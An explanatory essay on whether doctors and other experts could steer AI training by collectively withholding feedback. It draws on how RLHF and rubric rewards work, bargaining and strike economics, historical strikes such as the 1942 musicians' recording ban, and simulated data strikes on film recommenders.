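# Can Organized Withholding of Expert Feedback Steer How AI Systems Are Trained?

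## What experts supply to AI training and what it means to withhold it

Expert feedback consists of the demonstrations, corrections, preference judgements and grading criteria that skilled people supply to help developers train or test AI models. Doctors supply it for medical chatbots, translators for translation software, and programmers for coding tools. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), which announced a health service inside ChatGPT, reports that more than 260 physicians had given feedback on model outputs over 600,000 times in two years.

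Developers rely on these experts, so the experts could borrow a tactic from labor history and stop work together. A joint refusal might give them power over a developer, and they might be able to use that power to influence what a model learns or only what they are paid. The outcome depends on what the experts provide and what the developer then does with it.

A chatbot begins as a program that predicts the next word in a very large body of text. Such a program can continue a web page, but it answers questions unreliably. Developers call the later stages of training post-training, and expert feedback has most of its effect there. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of feedback in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors and used their work to retrain OpenAI's model GPT-3. The contractors preferred the answers of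 a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original, which had 175 billion.

### One answer, four kinds of feedback

A patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, might ask a chatbot whether ibuprofen is all right for back pain. If the chatbot replies that ibuprofen is fine with food, it misses that the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding. A doctor can improve on that answer in four ways.

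The doctor can write a good answer from scratch, which is called a demonstration. The developer trains the model to imitate it, adjusting the parameters so that the model is more likely to answer the question with her words. Ouyang and colleagues started this way, with demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts.

She can instead edit the chatbot's answer, striking out the reassurance and adding a warning. The developer can then train the model to imitate the edited answer, and can also use the edit as evidence that the new version is better than the original. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a paper on Meta's models, describes annotators who chose the better of two answers and then improved it, which ranked the edited answer first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third. Corrections also convey the expert's habits. The doctors in *Editing with AI* (2025) mostly found a model's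 answers to patients accurate, and edited them mainly to shorten them, soften a textbook tone and change timelines that one doctor said vary from doctor to doctor.

A preference judgement takes less effort. The doctor reads several answers and ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed each contractor between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. From these pairs the developer trains a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score *r* and predicts human preferences from the difference between two scores:

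P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answer A scores two points above answer B, the reward model predicts that a person would pick A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions match the recorded judgements as closely as possible. The match is never perfect, because the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The chatbot writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it tries to raise is roughly

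r(answer) − β · log(probability under the new model / probability under the imitation-trained model)

where the second term is a penalty for drifting too far from the model that imitated the demonstrations. Without it, training can find strange text that the reward model overrates. The whole procedure goes by the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its attraction for a developer is that the reward model can score answers to questions no doctor has seen: Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all.

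The fourth thing a doctor can supply is a rubric, a written list of what a good answer must contain. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the method, require that the criteria be explicit and separable, and that different graders can check each one independently. They trace how developers first used rubrics for testing and then turned them into a training signal. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the arithmetic. A grader, usually another model, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. With the weights Gunjal and colleagues chose, a rubric for the warfarin question might look like this:

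| Criterion | Label | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding | Essential | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Suggests asking the prescriber about another painkiller | Important | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Mentions relief without drugs, such as heat | Optional | 0.3 | no | yes |
| Avoids telling the patient to stop warfarin alone | Pitfall | 0.9 | yes | yes |
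| Reward | | | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Answer B omits the bleeding warning, the information the patient most needs, but earns the same reward as answer A. Doubling the weight of that warning changes the rewards to 0.74 for A and 0.49 for B. Whoever sets the weights therefore strongly influences what the model learns, and in this case Gunjal and colleagues set them by hand.

Training on rubrics also seems to work better than training on expert answers. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, a small model trained to imitate expert answers scored 20.4% on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, while one trained on human-written rubrics scored 34.8%. The comparison is somewhat biased toward rubrics, since HealthBench also uses physicians' rubrics for grading. Training on rubrics that a model had drafted from reference answers worked about as well, with a score of 35.9%.

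The last use of expert feedback is testing. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes HealthBench Professional as containing 525 cases, each with its own physician-written rubric. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports that OpenAI's physicians write realistic scenarios and the rubrics for them. Testing doesn't change the model's parameters, but the developer uses the results to decide which version to release and which weakness to work on next.

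### Paid work, by-products and the open web

The physicians in OpenAI's network supply feedback on purpose. *训练大模型的医生干不动了* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes three doctors who did the same in jobs training medical AI. One spent two months scoring conversations with a large internet company's health assistant. Two people scored each conversation and argued until they agreed, a team leader checked the result, and the scorers wrote suggestions for the next version. The doctor said the answers were visibly better within weeks. The most literal way for people in such jobs to withhold feedback is to decline the work.

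Other feedback is a by-product of ordinary work. Hospitals now use AI scribes, which draft a clinical note from a recorded visit, and clinicians correct the draft before signing it. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 such visits from one product. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change that the model's inputs do not support, such as a laboratory result the clinician knew. A model trained on these edits learns to make things up. Because real edits are not public, they trained models on partly simulated ones, and found that filtering out the unsupported changes kept much of the benefit of training while largely avoiding the inventions. By-product feedback is easy to collect, though it needs cleaning. It is also hard to withhold, because a clinician who stops correcting drafts leaves errors in patients' records.

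People can also withhold their conversations from training through opt-out settings, where these exist, but developers can change them. In January 2026, OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models on conversations in its health service. By December, according to *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026), OpenAI could train on ChatGPT conversations that used a patient's health records unless the patient turned this off.

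Developers also train models on finished work, such as articles, case reports and forum answers, that they collect from the web with crawlers (programs that copy web pages). The experts who wrote this work intended it for readers and may never learn that it was used to train a model. They can ask crawler owners not to copy their pages, which works to the extent that the owners comply.

### Stock and flow

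When experts refuse to give feedback, they withhold future work, but the refusal seldom affects work the developer already has. How much this matters depends on how quickly that work becomes outdated, which varies among the four kinds of feedback.

Preference judgements go out of date fairly quickly because they compare the outputs of a particular model. Ouyang and colleagues describe a cycle in which labelers compare answers from the current best model, and the developer uses the comparisons to train a new reward model and then a new chatbot. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta trained its reward model on all the preference data it had gathered so far, but used only the latest batches for a further stage that trains the chatbot directly on preferred and rejected answers. If Meta's annotators had stopped work midway, Meta could still have trained the reward model on all the earlier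 data, but it would have had only comparisons of older models' answers for the direct stage.

A rubric stays useful for much longer. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard asked experts to grade roughly 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades. The explanations became a rubric with four criteria, which a model applied throughout a training run that drew on 79,000 questions. They describe expert judgement as "captured once and replayed at scale". If the experts had gone on strike after grading those queries, they would have withheld nothing that the run needed. Experts would regain some leverage only when their field changed and made the rubric wrong, as a new blood thinner or a revised guideline could in medicine.

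To withdraw contributions they have already supplied, experts need the developer to delete them, which usually takes legal force. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *Data Leverage* that a developer can delete someone's data and still keep a model that learned from it, so deletion is effective only if the developer must also retrain or discard the model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete both its customers' photos and the face-recognition models it had trained on them. However, the online chapter *Flywheels and Bargaining Power* warns organizers that a strike cannot undo irrevocable licences or stop people from copying what is already public.

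### What counts as a data strike

A data strike is a coordinated refusal to supply data, or a coordinated deletion of data already supplied. Vincent and colleagues use a broader definition that includes a person acting alone. Coordination matters for expert feedback. All three doctors in Yicai's article quit, one after three years of labelling hospital records at falling pay, but each left separately, so their employers lost workers without facing a common demand.

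The variant closest to an expert refusal is what *Flywheels and Bargaining Power* calls a quality freeze, in which people keep using a system but stop correcting it or labeling its answers as good or failed. This also shows how a data strike differs from a consumer boycott, in which people stop buying. Vincent and colleagues give the example of an Amazon customer who keeps buying but stops writing reviews. Similarly, a doctor could keep paying for a chatbot but refuse to grade its answers.

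A lawsuit asks a court to compel the developer, and it can affect data the developer already has, which a refusal to supply data cannot. *A Harbinger of the Future of Content?* (2023) reports that in August 2023 the New York Times told OpenAI's crawler to stop collecting its pages, which applied to future articles, and considered legal action over the articles OpenAI already had.

Data poisoning means deliberately supplying bad data to make the model worse. It relies on deception and may be illegal, and in medicine it could harm patients. Vincent and colleagues note that if the developer detects the bad data and discards it, the effect shrinks to that of a strike. Their framework has one more tactic, conscious data contribution, in which people give their data to a competitor.

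Users revolted against platforms before there was a theory of data as labor. *Why Facebook users' "strikes" don't work (and how can we fix them)?* (2018) mentions a 2009 users' strike against the terms of service of the Spanish social network Tuenti and the 2015 disruption of the forum site Reddit. The theory came from economics. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier proposed in the 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?* that data should count as the labor of the people who produce it, as he and his co-authors recall in an article for Brookings. Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues developed this idea into a proposal in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018). They argued that companies treat user data as capital they created themselves, and that a "data labor movement" could be one counterweight. If data is labor, the people who produce it can strike, and in *Data Strikes* (2019) Vincent, Hecht and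 Sen evaluated what would happen if users withheld training data from a company's models. The 2021 framework then grouped strikes, poisoning and conscious contribution under the name "data leverage", meaning the power people have over a company because its technology depends on data they generate.

This literature was about the general public, who supply clicks and ratings. Experts differ in that they are few, and many have a contract and an employer they can refuse. Vincent's 2026 restatement, *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution*, acknowledges that as training sets grow, any small group matters less to a model's general abilities. But general-purpose models are also entering more specialties, and in some of them perhaps ten people can judge whether an answer is right. The guide predicts that scarce test data in particular will give such people leverage over developers,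 though this is still unconfirmed.

### Price, pace and direction

"Steering" AI training could mean changing the price of feedback, the pace of development, or the direction of training, meaning what the model learns to do. If a refusal changes only the price, the doctors might return at double the fee and grade by the same rubric as before. If it changes only the pace, the medical chatbot might ship six months late but otherwise be the same product. If it changes the direction, the developer might give the bleeding warning its double weight or agree that the chatbot will send certain questions to a pharmacist. A group can win a higher price without changing the direction, as happens in many ordinary strikes.

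Experts who supply feedback don't necessarily decide what a model is trained to do. Ouyang and colleagues write that their method fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the labelers and the researchers themselves, but the researchers wrote the labelers' instructions. They had labelers put helpfulness to the user first during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Which labelers gave the feedback mattered less than one might expect. Reward models trained on four groups of labelers predicted the preferences of a fifth group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. Those labelers were contractors judging everyday requests, however, and replacements for ten specialists in a rare disease would probably be less like the people they replaced.

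Experts who withhold feedback to steer training also remove their own judgements from the data, so the model learns from whoever stays. Unless their absence happens to push training the way they want, they can influence its direction only through a bargain in which the developer changes an instruction, a criterion or a weight to get them back.

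## How strikes create bargaining power

The deal experts can get from a developer depends on how much each side would lose without one. Suppose a group of doctors grades a medical chatbot's answers. In this invented example, a month of their feedback is worth V = 100 to the developer, and the doctors could earn r = 10 by spending the time on other work. Any price between 10 and 100 leaves both sides better off than no deal. The price within that range depends on the doctors' bargaining strength, b, the share of the gain that goes to them.

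The developer may also have a substitute, such as cheaper graders or machine-made judgements, that costs c. It will then pay the doctors no more than c, however much their feedback is worth:

price = r + b(min(V, c) − r)

Here min(V, c) means the smaller of V and c. With b = 0.5 and no substitute, the price is 10 + 0.5 × (100 − 10) = 55. With a substitute that costs 30, it is 10 + 0.5 × (30 − 10) = 20. The substitute lowers the doctors' fee by almost two thirds, even though their work is as good as before.

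A lower-quality substitute costs the developer more than its price. If the cheaper graders charge 30 but their work is worth only 80, the developer also loses 20 in value, so the true c is 50 and the doctors can get 30. They can get that much only if the developer notices the difference in quality.

The same arithmetic limits what the doctors can ask for besides money. If they want a change to the chatbot's rubric that would cost the developer 40 a month, a developer with no substitute could accept the change and pay a fee of 15, for the same total of 55. A developer with a substitute that costs 30 would refuse the change even if the doctors offered to work for nothing, but it might agree to a change that cost it 5. Experts with little leverage can therefore influence training if they ask for changes that cost the developer little.

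### Hicks's puzzle

None of this explains why anyone would strike. If both sides know that a strike would end at a price of 20, they can sign at 20 today and avoid the strike. Economists associate this puzzle with John Hicks, who wrote *The Theory of Wages* (1932). *Why are there strikes?* (2007), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the labor economist John Kennan, who argues that if a theory could predict when a strike will happen and how it will end, the two sides could use the theory to agree on that ending in advance. Hicks himself blamed "faulty negotiation" for most strikes, according to *Why Are There Strikes?* (Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas, 2020), a survey of the theory.

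Since the 1980s most economists have preferred another answer, that one side knows something the other doesn't. The doctors may not know whether the developer has a substitute. If it has none, they could get 55, and if it has one that costs 30, they could get only 20. The developer will say it has a substitute either way, so the doctors learn nothing by asking.

They can find out by threatening to strike. Say the contract runs for twelve months. The doctors demand 55 a month and announce that if the developer refuses, they will stop work for six months and then accept 20.

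| | Pays 55 at once | Refuses and sits out the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Developer with no substitute: gain over the year | 12 × 45 = 540 | 6 × 0 + 6 × 80 = 480 |
| Developer with a substitute: cost over the year | 12 × 55 = 660 | 6 × 30 + 6 × 20 = 300 |

A developer with no substitute pays the higher fee, because half a year without feedback would cost it more. A developer with a substitute refuses, and the strike goes ahead, leaving the developer and the doctors each 60 worse off than if they had signed at 20 on the first day. The doctors could not have known in advance whether the developer had a substitute, but demanding the higher fee was worth the risk if they thought there was more than a one-in-eight chance that it had none.

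Economists call this a screening model. Employers who need the workers more give in to the threat of a strike, so strikes happen at the employers who need the workers least.

The strike's weak point is the doctors' promise to stay out for six months. Once the developer refuses, the doctors can infer that it has a substitute, and they would do better to settle at 20 the next day. A developer with no substitute can foresee this and refuse as well. If it expects the doctors to give up after one month, the most it will pay at the outset falls from 60 to about 27. Chun and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a union that cannot commit to any delay between offers hardly strikes at all and the firm keeps all the gains. A union can support its commitment with a strike fund, a vote and rules against crossing the picket line. Freelance experts who grade answers from home usually have none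 of these, and each can free ride by quietly going back to work.

Chun and colleagues also raise an objection to the whole approach. A firm that can't afford higher wages could open its books and avoid the strike. Firms with slightly better finances would then have to do the same, until only the most profitable had a reason to keep their books closed. In the doctors' case, the developer could show them test results for a model trained on the substitute. It might hesitate to do so because competitors could learn from the same results how to manage without doctors.

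Kennan and Wilson (1989), in *Strategic Bargaining Models and Interpretation of Strike Data*, compared screening with two related models, using strike data from Canada and the United States. In a signalling model, the firm holds out to show that it places a low value on the work. Cramton and Tracy, in *Unions, Bargaining and Strikes*, explain that a firm that can afford a good wage will agree to it quickly to avoid a dispute, while a firm that values the work less will sit through a dispute to get a lower wage. Kennan and Wilson later found that this model produces strikes of realistic length only if unions are implausibly impatient for their money.

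The other alternative is a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up and the winner takes everything. This fits disputes over things the parties can't split. Chun and colleagues give the example of American strikes in the late nineteenth century, which were mostly about whether the employer would recognize the union. Experts and developers can compromise on a fee, and even on the weight of a criterion in a rubric. Compromising on who has the final word on the rubric is harder, so a dispute over that could last longer than one over pay.

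Workers can also pressure an employer while still earning wages. In a holdout, they keep working under the expired contract while negotiations continue, often doing no more than the rules require. Cramton and Tracy (1992), in *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining*, found that American unions were more likely to strike than hold out after real wages had dropped or unemployment had declined. A drop in real wages makes the old contract worth less, and lower unemployment makes it easier for strikers to find other income. A quality freeze by an AI system's users resembles a holdout because it does some harm to the developer while leaving the users' own work largely intact.

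Strikes can also make sense when both sides know everything, if the outcome affects later negotiations. Hicks thought that able union leaders strike occasionally to keep employers aware of their power, since "weapons grow rusty if unused". Chun and colleagues model the employer's side of this. They assume that a union dissolves if it loses a strike, which frees the firm from ever negotiating again. A strike then occurs when

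2C < δ(1 − λ)(e_u + e_f) / (1 − δ)

where C is what the strike costs each side, λ is the union's chance of winning, e_u and e_f are what the union and the firm spend on preparing for each round of talks, and δ is the weight they give the next round relative to the present one. Take an even chance of winning and a combined preparation cost of 4 (again invented). If δ is 0.5, the two sides fight only if the strike would cost each of them less than 1. If δ is 0.9, they fight even if it would cost each of them almost 9. A developer that expects to buy medical feedback for many years thus has more reason to break the first organized group of doctors than one that needs a single batch.

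### When a group has power

The bargaining formula takes the cost of a substitute as given. Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), asked more broadly when a group of workers can raise its pay without losing much of its work. Hicks refined Marshall's answer, which economists now teach as the Hicks–Marshall conditions. A group is in a strong position if customers keep buying the product when its price rises, the employer can't easily switch to other inputs, suppliers of those inputs can't expand without charging more, and the group's pay is a small part of total costs.

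The first condition depends on whether the experts confront one developer or all of them. If a single developer raises the price of its medical chatbot to cover higher expert fees, hospitals can move to a rival's product, so that developer will resist. If every developer faces the same demand, none loses customers to the others. Chun and colleagues point to the American coal and garment industries of the 1930s, where competing firms accepted unions more readily once a union had organized much of the industry. To gain this advantage, experts would have to organize across developers, and many already work for several through the same contracting firms.

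Of the conditions for bargaining power, expert feedback varies most in how easily developers can switch to other inputs. An old rubric can replace new work for much longer than old preference judgements can. A program can check answers in some subjects, such as mathematics and programming, but in others only another specialist can tell a good answer from one that is merely plausible.

Even where a developer can switch to an alternative, that alternative may be in short supply. A developer that replaces striking specialists in a rare disease with other specialists in that disease will soon run short of them and have to offer higher pay. With a grading model, however, it can produce millions of judgements at about the same cost apiece. A grading model that works therefore threatens specialists' bargaining power more than their colleagues do.

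The last condition looks the most promising for experts, because when an input forms a small share of total cost, paying more for it adds little to the total. Marshall's example was plasterers, whose wages are a small part of the price of a house. If expert feedback made up 2% of the cost of a model, doubling the experts' pay would raise the total by 2%, and the developer might prefer that to a late release. But a developer that buys feedback in many specialties may refuse ten cardiologists' demands because other specialists would then make their own. For a small company that makes only a cardiology tool, cardiologists' fees could be one of the largest costs.

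Hicks added a qualification here, which matters a great deal for AI. If the developer can buy its other inputs at a fixed price, then a 1% rise in the price of feedback reduces the amount it buys by

(1 − s)σ + sη

percent. In this formula s is the share of feedback in total cost, σ measures how readily the developer switches between feedback and other inputs, and η is the percentage fall in sales when the product's price rises by 1%. Setting η at 1.5, and choosing the other values for illustration, gives these losses of work after a 10% increase in fees:

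| Share of total cost | Hard to replace (σ = 0.2) | Easy to replace (σ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.3% | 29.7% |
| 50% | 8.5% | 22.5% |

Making up a small share of a developer's costs helps experts only if they are hard to replace, specifically when σ is smaller than η. Otherwise it slightly weakens their position, because the developer can swap out 2% of its inputs without rearranging much else. The first thing to establish is therefore how easily developers can replace them.

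### What strikers have won

The screening model predicts that wages fall as a strike drags on, since a long strike reveals an employer who can't or won't pay. *Strikes, Wages, and Private Information* (McConnell, 1989) found this pattern in about 3,000 American labor contracts from 1970 to 1981, with real wages about 3% lower after a strike of a hundred days. But David Card compared wage changes from one Canadian contract to the next and found no systematic relation with strikes, and Cynthia Gramm, using American data, found that wages rose with the length of the strike.

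Even McConnell's 3% is far smaller than the drop in the doctors' example, where the price after a strike is 64% below the price without one. Real unions probably have a fair idea of what an employer can pay, since their members see its operations every day. Contractors who grade a chatbot's answers see much less of the developer's business, and often don't know what it does with their work. Private information could matter more in their disputes than it did in factories, though nobody has measured this.

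Whether strikes raise pay seems to depend on the period. In *Economic Outcomes of Strikers in an Era of Weak Unions*, Massenkoff and Wilmers (2024) followed American workers through a long-running household survey. Strikers' wages rose by between 5% and 10% before the 1980s but did not rise afterwards. Massenkoff and Wilmers checked the result against other surveys and union contracts, and found no gains in hours or benefits either. The share of workers who took part in strikes fell by 90% between 1970 and 2000. In *Desperate measures*, Rosenfeld used records of nearly every authorized stoppage between 1984 and 2002 and similarly found that strikes no longer raised overall pay, even in industries and regions where unions remained relatively well established.

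The turning point in the American data is 1981, when President Reagan fired the country's striking air traffic controllers and permanently replaced them. Private employers then became more willing to do the same. In the bargaining formula, c fell because employers discovered they could use a substitute they had previously thought unacceptable. Most experts who supply feedback to AI developers would start from this weaker position and without a union. Unions mattered even in the 1880s, when workers without a union still accounted for two fifths of American strikes. By one estimate from the government's strike records of that decade, a union's involvement raised a strike's chance of success by 32 percentage points.

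A strike can succeed even if wages stay the same, because many later strikes were attempts to prevent a cut. In 1994, for example, the tire maker Bridgestone/Firestone demanded rotating twelve-hour shifts and 30% lower pay for new hires, and 4,200 workers walked out. The company hired replacements and imposed terms that cut pay for some jobs by $5.34 an hour. The contract that ended the dispute in December 1996 put wages only 35 cents above their 1994 level, but it was much better for the workers than the terms the company had imposed.

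### Damage that employers see too late

Krueger and Mas (2002), in *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations*, used the Firestone dispute to study what happens to quality when an employer keeps producing without its regular workers. Firestone's plant in Decatur, Illinois, made a tire that later became notorious because its tread could peel off at speed. Krueger and Mas compared damage and injury claims across years for tires from Decatur and from two other Firestone plants that made the same tire without a comparable dispute. Four years after production, tires made in Decatur during the dispute were at least 15 times more likely to have led to a claim than tires from the other plants. After adjusting for the number of tires, their age and their type, they still found more than four times as many claims as they would otherwise have expected. They attribute more than 40 deaths to the excess defects.

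Krueger and Mas conclude that the conflict itself, more than the replacement workers' lack of skill, produced many of the bad tires. Complaints were relatively rare for tires made in early 1995, when many replacements were at work. They peaked for tires made in early 1994, when the company demanded its concessions, and again from the end of 1995, when returning strikers worked beside the people who had taken their jobs. Krueger and Mas warn against generalizing from one company. But a developer that defeats its striking experts and then takes them back could face the same problem, because careless grading is at least as hard to spot as a careless join in a tire.

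Nurses are more like the experts who give feedback to AI systems, since their work requires training and judgement. *Do Strikes Kill?* (Gruber and Kleiner, 2012) studied nurses' strikes in New York State between 1983 and 2004. It compared patients admitted during a strike with patients at the same hospital at other times and at other hospitals in the region. The in-hospital death rate was 18.3% higher for patients admitted during a strike, and the rate of readmission within 30 days was 5.7% higher.

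The working paper behind that article covers 50 strikes. In 13 of them, according to news reports, the hospital brought in replacement nurses. Gruber and Kleiner found that these hospitals admitted about as many patients as usual, while admissions at the others fell by more than half. But care still got worse at the hospitals that used replacements. Their death rate rose by 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.35 points at hospitals that apparently used none. Thirteen strikes are too few to tell whether that small difference is real.

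Harm of this kind gives strikers little leverage because employers may not notice it until the dispute is over. Gruber and Kleiner needed two decades of hospital records to detect it, and admissions during a strike would have looked normal to an administrator. Firestone's tires passed the standard speed test during the dispute, although the Decatur tires failed sooner than others when engineers ran them until they burst. The company recalled the tires in August 2000, more than three years after it had settled with the union, and its market value fell from $16.7 billion to $7.5 billion within four months. If its managers had foreseen that loss in 1994, they would presumably have offered the union much more.

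In the doctors' example, such an employer believes that c is 30 when it is really 50 or higher. AI developers could make the same mistake if they count the graded answers they receive but cannot check the grading well. They can avoid it by testing the resulting model, but the best tests in medicine depend on rubrics that physicians write. Doctors who withheld their test cases along with their feedback would make the product worse and the decline harder for the developer to detect. They might gain more by publishing tests that showed what was going wrong.

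### The musicians' recording ban

The recording ban of 1942 to 1944 is an unusually close precedent for a refusal by experts, because American musicians were making the records that replaced them. Radio stations and jukebox owners played these records where they might once have hired a band. James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, wanted the record companies to pay royalties to the union, which would spend the money on concerts and other projects for its members. From August 1, 1942, the union barred its members from recording for commercial companies. They could still play concerts and live radio, so they lost their recording fees but not their whole living.

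The companies had expected the ban, so during July the three largest, RCA Victor, Columbia and Decca, rushed their most popular artists into the studio, among them Bing Crosby, Glenn Miller, Count Basie and Duke Ellington. For several months after the ban began, the public hardly noticed it. When the new recordings ran low, the companies released takes they had earlier rejected and reissued records from as far back as 1925.

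Some of the old recordings sold better than they had the first time. Columbia had recorded "All or Nothing at All" in 1939 with the bandleader Harry James and a little-known singer, Frank Sinatra, and sold about 5,000 copies. In 1943 it reissued the record with Sinatra's name at the top, and it stayed on the best-seller list for 18 weeks. Rudy Vallée's 1931 version of "As Time Goes By" reached number one after the film *Casablanca* revived the song.

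The companies also found a gap in the ban, which covered instrumentalists but not singers. Columbia recorded Sinatra with a vocal group instead of an orchestra, and seven of the nine songs it released from those sessions became hits. A New York disc jockey, Martin Block, had friends send him records from England, where there was no ban. The union stopped this by calling the radio station's orchestra out on strike until the station agreed not to play any record made since the ban began.

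All these substitutes grew worse with time. *Wage Bargaining with Time-Varying Threats* (Cramton and Tracy, 1994) analyses disputes in which the cost of holding out changes as inventories run down or replacements arrive. In its model, the wage depends mainly on what each side could do in the long run, and disputes last longer when costs rise over time. The recording ban fits this model well. The companies' stockpiles delayed the settlement, but they still had to pay because the public wanted new songs and the companies could not make proper ones without musicians.

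The companies with the smallest catalogues gave in first. Decca settled in September 1943, and Capitol followed in October. Capitol had issued its first records only a month before the ban and had almost nothing to reissue. Both agreed to pay into a relief fund that the union controlled. RCA Victor and Columbia held out for another year and took their case to the government. The National War Labor Board ordered the union to end the ban, and President Roosevelt wrote to Petrillo in October 1944 asking him to comply, but Petrillo refused. By then the two companies' rivals had been selling new recordings for more than a year. RCA Victor and Columbia accepted much the same terms on November 11, and RCA Victor had a band in the studio within hours.

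Once Decca had signed, the remaining companies also lost customers with each month of delay, because listeners could buy new music elsewhere. Experts could try to divide AI developers in the same way, by settling early with whichever one has the smallest stock of past feedback. The comparison is limited because a developer can keep using a good rubric for years, while listeners tire of old songs. Developers can also copy a rival's outputs, which record companies could not legally do with a rival's records.

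The musicians won their royalties but didn't slow the spread of recorded music. Americans bought 127 million records in 1941 and 400 million in 1947. By refusing to record, however, the musicians gave up their influence over what was recorded, and the ban helped change what Americans listened to in ways the union probably didn't want. Singers kept recording while bands could not, and after the strike they dominated popular music. The big bands were already struggling because the army had drafted many of their players and fuel rationing made touring difficult, but the ban hastened their decline. Bebop, the new style that Charlie Parker and Dizzy Gillespie were developing, went largely unrecorded until small labels took it up in 1944.

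The fund lasted only a few years in its original form. In 1947 Congress passed the Taft–Hartley Act, which restricted payments by employers to unions, ruling out a royalty fund under the union's sole control. Petrillo called a second recording ban in 1948, which lasted nearly a year. The settlement moved the royalties into a trust fund, run by an independent trustee, that paid musicians to give free public concerts. It did not stop radio stations and jukebox owners from playing the records.

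## How much a model loses when some contributors stop

The recording ban worked because almost every instrumentalist stayed out. If only 30% of a model's contributors leave, the model usually gets worse by much less than 30%, because each extra batch of training data improves it less than the one before.

Researchers describe this with a learning curve, which relates a model's error to the number of training examples, N. Over a wide range it has the form

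error = floor + a · N^(−b)

The floor is the error that no amount of data would remove, for instance because some questions have no single right answer. The rest is the reducible error. The constant a sets its size, and the exponent b determines how quickly it falls as data accumulates. If a share s of the data disappears at random, the reducible error grows by a factor of (1 − s)^(−b), which gives these increases:

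| Share of data lost | b = 0.1 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.6% | 11% |
| 50% | 7.2% | 23% |
| 90% | 26% | about 100% |

To raise the reducible error by half, a strike would have to remove 98% of the data if b is 0.1, or 74% if b is 0.3. The total error rises by less, because the floor doesn't change. If the floor is half of a model's error, a 3.6% rise in the reducible part raises the total by 1.8%.

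Both values of b are realistic. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained translation, language, image and speech models on increasingly large subsets of the same data and found exponents between 0.07 and 0.35. Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, at which a 30% strike would raise the reducible error by 20% or 43%, respectively. Better model designs lowered the error but left the exponent unchanged.

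In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that b is about one third for today's language models during pre-training, the first stage of training, which uses large amounts of text. Two estimates from the Chinchilla family of models are 0.28 and 0.37. Liu and Gore also suspect that the number of training steps limits this stage more than the amount of unique text does. If they are right, a developer that lost some of its text could partly compensate by training on the rest again.

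### A simulated strike by film fans

In their 2019 simulation, Vincent and colleagues tested how a data strike would affect a recommender system, such as the program that suggests films on a streaming site. They used two public datasets from the film-rating site MovieLens. The smaller contains a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people, and the larger 20 million ratings. They removed randomly chosen groups of users, from 0.01% to 99% of the total, and retrained the recommender each time.

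Their measure, "surfaced hits", is the share of the films people like that would reach the top of their lists. Suppose a user gave at least four stars to eight films in the test data. The recommender ranks all of that user's test films, and the researchers count how many of the eight favorites are in its top eight. They add up these counts across users and divide by the total number of favorites, so a perfect recommender scores 100%.

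Strikers in the simulation delete their ratings but keep using the site as guests, who see films ranked by average rating. Boycotters delete their ratings and leave, so they contribute no hits. Vincent and colleagues considered 30% a realistic turnout because surveys in Europe and the United States had found that 28% to 35% of consumers had at some point boycotted a company or deliberately bought from one for political reasons.

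With all the data, the recommender trained on the smaller dataset scored 77.4%. A 30% strike reduced this to 76.7%, and a 30% boycott reduced it to 53.9%. Nearly all of the drop from the boycott came from lost customers, since losing 30% of them would by itself lower the score to about 54.2%.

The strike looks more serious when compared with what personalization adds. Showing everyone the same ranking by average rating would lower performance by only about 1.4 percentage points, because MovieLens users like most of the films they rate. The strike therefore removed 50.2% of the benefit of personalization in the smaller dataset and 37.0% in the larger one. Vincent and colleagues cite an estimate that personalization accounts for $1 billion of Netflix's revenue.

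However, much of the loss fell on the strikers, who gave up personalized recommendations. People who did not strike lost 25.4% of the benefit in the smaller dataset and 4.2% in the larger one. A strike against the larger recommender would have needed 77% of users to hurt the others as much as a 30% strike did in the smaller dataset. The larger dataset has 20 times as many ratings, so the users who stay have usually already expressed most of the tastes of those who leave.

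Strikes usually did more harm to people who resembled the strikers. Vincent and colleagues also used the smaller dataset to simulate strikes by half of a particular group. When half of the women withdrew their ratings, hits fell by 0.38% for the remaining women and 0.09% for other users. When half of the horror fans did so, hits fell by 0.24% for the remaining horror fans and 0.03% for other users. When half of the men did so, the losses were almost equal for the remaining men and other users, because men had supplied three quarters of the ratings and shaped everyone's recommendations. A strike by half of the artists slightly improved recommendations for the other artists.

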